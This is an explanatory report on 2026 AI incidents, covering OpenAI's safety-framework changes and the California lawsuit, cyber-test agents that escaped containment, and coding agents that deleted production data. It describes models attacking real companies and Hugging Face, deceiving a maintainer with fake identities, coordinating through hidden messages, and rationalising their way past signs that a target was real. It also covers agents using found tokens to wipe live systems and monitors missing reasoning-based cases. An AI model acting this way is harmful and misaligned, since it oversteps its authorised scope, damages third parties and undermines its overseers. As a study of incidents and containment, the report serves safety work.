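SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, since a detailed commitment is easier to break than a vague one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

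The new document repeats the definitions of High and Critical cybersecurity capability almost word for word, as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3". But OpenAI did not carry over the specific duties attached to them in the older table, such as misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Instead, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which OpenAI itself determines. Most of the new document's tiers for loss of control, the category that covers models evading their developers, are "exploratory" and may change substantially. OpenAI must publish any material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

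Anthropic had split its commitments in this way before OpenAI did. According to Gallagher, it published a separate compliance framework, much thinner than its voluntary policy, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The OpenAI requirement at issue in February now appears only in the document that the company no longer offers as its framework under SB 53, so a similar lapse with a later model would be harder to challenge under that law.

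### The argument over the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Critics then argued that OpenAI had passed the higher of its two thresholds, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached this threshold, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

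Johnston thought that on "a plain reading" the models met the Critical threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Johnston acknowledged that "all severity levels" might include flaws that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system, and that it was unclear whether the models had exploited any of those. The second condition doesn't contain that phrase, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack strategy was new.

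Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly operated on their own for days, so the same exception could hardly cover them, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised that the board's safety committee would oversee a thorough review with external advisers, followed by a technical report. OpenAI partly answered the question on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part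 in the intrusion.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said it was the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI had therefore not classified the unreleased model from July as Critical, but neither statement explains why.

After the intrusion, OpenAI slowed its work but did not stop it. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the promise to "halt further development" again depends partly on wording, because the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified the necessary safeguards. In 2025 the company also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*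 (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra.

OpenAI also expanded its internal monitoring after the intrusion. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring OpenAI described in February included no such duty to intervene.

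### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for enforcing the state's laws against companies such as OpenAI. In February 2026 his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The office opened a formal investigation in September, after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

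Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice presented the case as a response to cybersecurity incidents. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) that the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance.

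These are allegations, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have decided whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53. The facts are unusually easy to establish because the rule and OpenAI's explanation are both public. A judge would mainly have to decide whether a company can determine what its own safety rule means on the day the rule first applies to one of its products.

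## Cyber tests whose isolation failed

The Hugging Face intrusion began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI needs to know this before it can rate a model High or Critical in cybersecurity. Within two weeks of the intrusion's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that models had attacked real targets during tests.

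Many of these tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises. The testers hide secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the classifiers (automatic filters) that block hacking in the public product, so that they can measure everything the model can do. People outside the test are therefore less protected than when an ordinary customer uses the same model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that switching off the classifiers "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

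Somebody has to state that a test is isolated, configure the isolation, check it, and be able to halt a run. In tests built by the company Irregular, nobody checked the isolation. AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose and did not tell them how they could use it. OpenAI had a boundary and received an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but its staff let the test continue.

### Irregular's connected machines

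Irregular, the security lab that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, builds and helps run cyber tests for several AI developers. In the prompts for some of these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts. On 23 July it began the search, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it had searched. Four of those runs were against the same organisation.

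The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an outside review, Anthropic found more tests with internet access, and among them a fourth incident, from January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Using Claude to review Claude is not ideal, but the search found every incident Anthropic already knew about.

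The worst damage occurred because Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September report, the model also deleted records.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke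 into outside systems. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also run on connected machines in Irregular's tests after testers told them they had no internet access. One of them broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had told OpenAI about this on 29 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts three breaches at three labs involving one vendor, and describes a problem in the testing supply chain. This resembles the difficulty Neumann and Singh described, in which each company can see only the components it manages.

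Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the vendor's account. Its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but they missed this website because it was obscure. The prompt listed the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model kept to them. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with the customer, which suggests that the companies had never properly settled whether these machines should be online. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which explains the clash of names. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so Irregular's explanation seems incomplete.

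Both companies could have stopped these runs, but neither was monitoring them closely enough to know that it should. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. PyPI's own security system removed the malicious package, although PyPI had no part in the test and didn't know about it.

Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and customers expect results within about 48 to 72 hours. These are reasonable excuses for missing a strange transcript, but not for missing the internet connection. Trying to load a public web page from one of the test machines before the first run would have revealed the fault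 without anyone reading the logs. This is the same kind of test as using the expense assistant's token to request a one-cent payment from the accounting service.

Anthropic's sentence about internet access also gave the model a reason to misread what it found. Hacking tests commonly include realistic websites and companies, so a model that has been told it is offline can easily mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

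### AISI's deliberate internet access

In late July, AISI compared two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

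In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier.

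According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the simulated networks that the agents were supposed to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI meant to authorise attacks on those networks only, but it didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The network permitted far more than AISI had authorised, so the agents had to work out for themselves which actions were authorised.

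The missing instruction explains some of the 19 actions better than others. An agent told to find its own tools might reasonably think it could register an account with an outside service, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. It would have much less reason to think that any tester wanted it to deceive a stranger. AISI also made mistakes in some prompts that led agents to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no solution within its scope. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

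AISI's sandbox protected AISI from the agents, and none of them tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But people outside AISI had almost no protection. AISI could have limited what these agents could access, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests. It had earlier judged open access an acceptable risk and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

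On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It probably helped that AISI had configured the test, monitored its own network and could stop the runs without consulting another company. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. Monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked them sooner, and AISI says it is now introducing such monitoring.

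### OpenAI's decision on 27 June

OpenAI's test had working controls to keep it isolated, but the agents breached them and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had a good opportunity to intervene two weeks earlier.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents in the test were using shared internal software to leave messages for one another and move through the network. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

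The on-call staff had some excuse, since they were looking at hacking during a hacking test and the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network. They may not have known that another team had already seen agents using the message board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that even the leaders of the security response in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant.

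Still, the responders had understood the alert correctly. The agents were supposed to work separately on separate tasks, but the responders had found them communicating through a system that OpenAI provided for installing software. OpenAI would have lost some test results and a little time by stopping the run, whereas letting it continue exposed the company, and possibly others, to whatever the agents did next. When continuing a run risks so much more than stopping it, staff should not need proof of a breach before they stop it.

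It is less clear who could have overruled them, because "advised" could mean either that the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test or that they were giving an opinion to someone who did. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. Both plans suggest that in June OpenAI had not firmly established either the authority or the means to stop everything quickly.

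Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared software. It took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

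The restart therefore seems at least as serious a mistake as the decision on 27 June. Before resuming the tests, OpenAI already had clear evidence that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. The people in charge of the response still did not have the May observations, from which they would have learned that the agents had been getting out for weeks. They fixed the weakness they knew about and resumed testing without establishing that the whole boundary was secure.

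US agencies have since addressed this point in voluntary guidance from October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten practices, one of which is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming an agent's activity. It defines incidents to include significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits, so AISI's case counts as one even though AISI had never written down the limits on internet use.

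The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

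OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The 27 June alert came 14 days before the break-in, and people read it and understood much of what it meant. Better detection would not have helped unless someone also had a duty to act on it, so OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is probably a more important change than the monitoring. Under that rule, the June run should have stopped because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

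### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests but had paid too little attention to tests run by outside partners. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

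- **Isolation.** By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- **Escape attempts.** Before the evaluation, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- **Solvable tasks.** The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when the intended one is closed.
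- **Explicit scope.** Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Testers phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access".
- **Real-time monitoring.** A monitor that has the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

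If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic has resumed external tests under these rules and says it follows them itself.

The rule about phrasing replaces a factual claim, "You do not have internet access", with an instruction, "You should not access the internet". A configuration error can make the claim false without anyone noticing, and a model that then finds a connection has to infer whether the claim is wrong or the connection is part of the simulation. The instruction prohibits using the connection whether or not it is real.

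An instruction still doesn't block any action by itself. Anthropic's later experiments with transcripts from the incidents show how much its effect can vary. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 carried it out much less often. Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions as researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

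The rules would have helped in different ways in the three cases. Verifying the isolation would very likely have exposed the fault in Irregular's tests. It would not have helped AISI, which knew its machines were connected and instead needed a clearer scope and live monitoring. A simple connection test would have missed OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI's controls did block ordinary attempts to reach the internet. Letting the model try to escape beforehand might have revealed the weakness, although a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't find a way out that time. After 27 June, OpenAI mainly needed someone to stop the run.

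Anthropic assigns most of these checks to its partners, which makes sense because they control the machines. But Anthropic wrote the sentence about internet access in the July cases, and whoever makes a claim should have evidence for it. A partner could give the developer a dated record of failed connection attempts from the machines that will run the test. This would take a few minutes, and the developer would no longer have to rely on its understanding of what the partner had agreed. Irregular also intends to recheck its tests before each run, because someone may register a fictional company's name as a real website at any time.

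One company set these conditions for its own partners, and another developer could accept weaker ones. On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. A vendor such as Irregular serves several developers, so it would find a shared standard easier to follow than separate rules for each.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

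In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) It argued that Claude had been given a false description of its situation and told to attack things, and had behaved sensibly given both. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

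By 31 August the company was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now found that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

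Several experiments led to this change. In one, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed. In another, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the test. This suggests fairly strongly that the model could interpret the evidence correctly and that something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

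The encouraging example from July, in which the research model stopped its attack, also looks weaker now. When researchers reran the model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and the names matched. It almost never questioned that assumption.

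The September account deserves more weight than the July one because it rests on much more work and is less flattering to Anthropic's models, but it still comes from the developer. Evidence from inside the models suggests that Mythos 5's statements may not always have matched its internal state, though Anthropic describes this evidence as weak.

Irregular disagrees, at least about the incident with the matching names. It thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's abilities or behaviour, because the website was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily break into it. How easily a model can break into a website has little bearing on whether it should have tried. Irregular is right that the same mistake by models from different developers points to a common cause in the environment. But those developers may also train their models in similar ways,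 so the models may share the same fault.

The low number of incidents doesn't settle the question either. Incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but many of those runs may never have given it a reason to look for a real target. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, where every agent was online and the task was hard.

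The labels "operational failure" and "alignment failure" are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. They also would not have happened if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real. The first label holds whoever builds and checks the test responsible, and the second holds whoever trains the model responsible, so a company that uses only one label overlooks one party's responsibility.

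Isolation deserves priority in the next test because testers can check it in advance, while alignment is much harder to check. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In a later simulation based on the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30 percent of the time, which is a real improvement but still far too high to make a closed connection unnecessary. The OpenAI case shows the limit of isolation, since a model that is good enough at finding flaws may also find them in its own sandbox. As models get better at this, containment depends more on whether they try to get out.

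Monitoring can have the same problem. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Evaluators therefore need at least one monitor that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. AISI's alert came from network traffic, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from unusual use of credentials.

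In September Anthropic thought this kind of misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. A month later it reported milder cases from other tests and from its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
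- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR summarised the post in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). According to the summary, the detailed examples came from harmless tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought that stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. It turned off live internet access in all its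 internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place.

### The independent reviews

Most information about these incidents comes from the organisations involved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has been the main outside reviewer. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published a report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

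In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for a similar investigation. It gives METR access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. AISI also intends to work with METR, but was still settling the review's scope when it disclosed its incident.

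In October, METR published a separate review concerning Anthropic, which readers could easily mistake for the investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions.

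Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run cyber tests securely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI has said it will take part. The paper does not seem to have been published yet. Irregular works with several leading developers and has seen this failure as a vendor, so it is well placed to explain how two companies can each assume the other has closed a connection.

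## Coding agents with more access than their rules allowed

The agents in the cyber tests broke into systems they were not meant to touch. A *coding agent*, which writes software and runs commands for a programmer, usually works inside a company's own systems, with whatever access the company's staff have given it. Some of its commands can delete things that customers depend on. Companies therefore keep *production*, the live systems that customers use, separate from *staging*, a copy where programmers try out changes.

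Coding agents reportedly deleted live systems or data at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Both companies had rules that should have prevented this, but each agent was able to do it with access that its operator already had.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon uses its coding agent, Kiro, and also sells it to other companies. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had played a part in a second outage, according to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate"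 a customer-facing system*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions. No customer had asked about the interruption. The company attributed it to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

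The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A 13-hour outage can be confined to one minor service in one region. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* also points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon's position on the other outage is harder to follow. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the outage affected some other part of Amazon.

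The main disagreement is about the cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Anyone with that role could have deleted the environment, but this explains only why the deletion was possible. If the Financial Times is right, it happened because the agent chose to do it, and an engineer with a small fix to make would rarely start by deleting a live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures to support this. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

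"User error" also does not specify which user made the error. The engineer used the role, but someone else may have configured it, and Amazon has not said who did.

### How an agent gets around a rule meant for people

A role on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. When an engineer takes on a role, AWS issues a temporary credential, and a program the engineer starts can use it too. If an agent sends a command to delete an environment, AWS checks whether the role allows deletion. It doesn't check whether the engineer or the agent came up with the command.

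The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that operator's permissions. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but in both incidents the engineers could go ahead without it.

A company that requires a second person to approve every change can enforce the rule with software that holds each change until it is approved. An agent then has to wait like everyone else. Or the company can give engineers a role that lets them make changes alone, and trust them to ask first. This works fairly well with people, who know the rule, expect to answer for breaking it and tend to hesitate before deleting something. An agent that inherits the role has the same access but lacks those reasons for restraint.

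Amazon says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action. However, the request goes to the engineer running it, so the person who wants the job finished also approves the steps. A two-person rule requires someone else's approval because one person's judgment may be wrong. Amazon has not said whether Kiro requested authorisation before deleting the environment. If it did, and the engineer agreed to a clearly labelled deletion, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had approved the whole job in advance, nobody decided whether to delete the environment.

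Programmers often give up such checks to save time. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live site while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. The deletion included a database with years of course data. The agent should only have cleaned up duplicates, but a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to misidentify which systems were real. Claude Code can be set to ask before taking such destructive steps, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He recovered the data with help from AWS.

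### What peer review adds

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The change suggests that an engineer could previously get this access without a second person's review, whatever the normal practice was. Companies often add safeguards against user error, so the change is compatible with the claim that user error alone caused the outage, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile.

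Peer review becomes a technical control if software withholds access until a colleague approves it and the agent cannot record that approval itself. How much the review catches then depends on what the colleague sees. "Production access" might mean permission to run one command or to work on the live system for an hour. Someone who approves an hour of access for a small repair has approved everything the role can do in that hour, including a deletion the agent has not yet proposed. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access for agents.

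Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. This stricter rule is probably better, because reviewers can't be relied on to read everything they approve, and a narrow role limits the damage when they don't. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software for checking code, so it has an interest in the result.

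In March 2026, Amazon's retail business faced a similar problem after a series of outages on its shopping site, including four serious ones in a single week (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Nolan reports that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have".

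That is a better explanation than "user error" alone, because it includes the missing limit. But the sign-off rule works only if someone knows which changes an AI helped to make. When an agent works under an engineer's role, the access logs may show only the engineer. If the agent had its own account with fewer permissions, the logs would identify it, and it could not use the engineer's broader role.

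### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds on 24 April.

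By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at Railway, and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove domain names. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production data.

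The agent was working under written safety rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted one rule against guessing and another beginning "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and admitted to violating every principle it had been given. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the second rule did not literally cover it, although the rule's purpose is obvious. A list of forbidden commands can easily have such gaps, because its author has to think of each danger in advance.

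The agent's answer, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can say what will appease a user. Anthropic had to learn the same caution after its cyber incidents. The deletion alone supports Crane's main conclusion, that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

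Some social media users said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. That distinction would matter in judging a human employee, who isn't entitled to use every key they find, but it matters much less for access control. A coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer can usually open the files that the programmer can open, and so can use any token it finds there. The Cursor agent inherited access to a programmer's files, much as Kiro had inherited an engineer's role.

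Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that any token gives full access. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab contradicts this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

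Both men are partly right. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But the tokens Abdelwahab describes differ in which part of an account they give access to. He mentions none that allows only one kind of action, such as managing domain names. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, even the narrowest suitable token would probably have allowed the deletion.

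Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it. The API, which other software uses, deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. Crane wants every destructive request to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. This would have stopped the agent, but it would also stop scripts that customers run unattended. Abdelwahab points out that these scripts rely on the API to carry out whatever they request. A delay is the better compromise, since a script can still delete a volume and a person has two days to notice. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API within days and announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May.

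PocketOS's recent backups seemed to have disappeared with the database. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and explains that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. The newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

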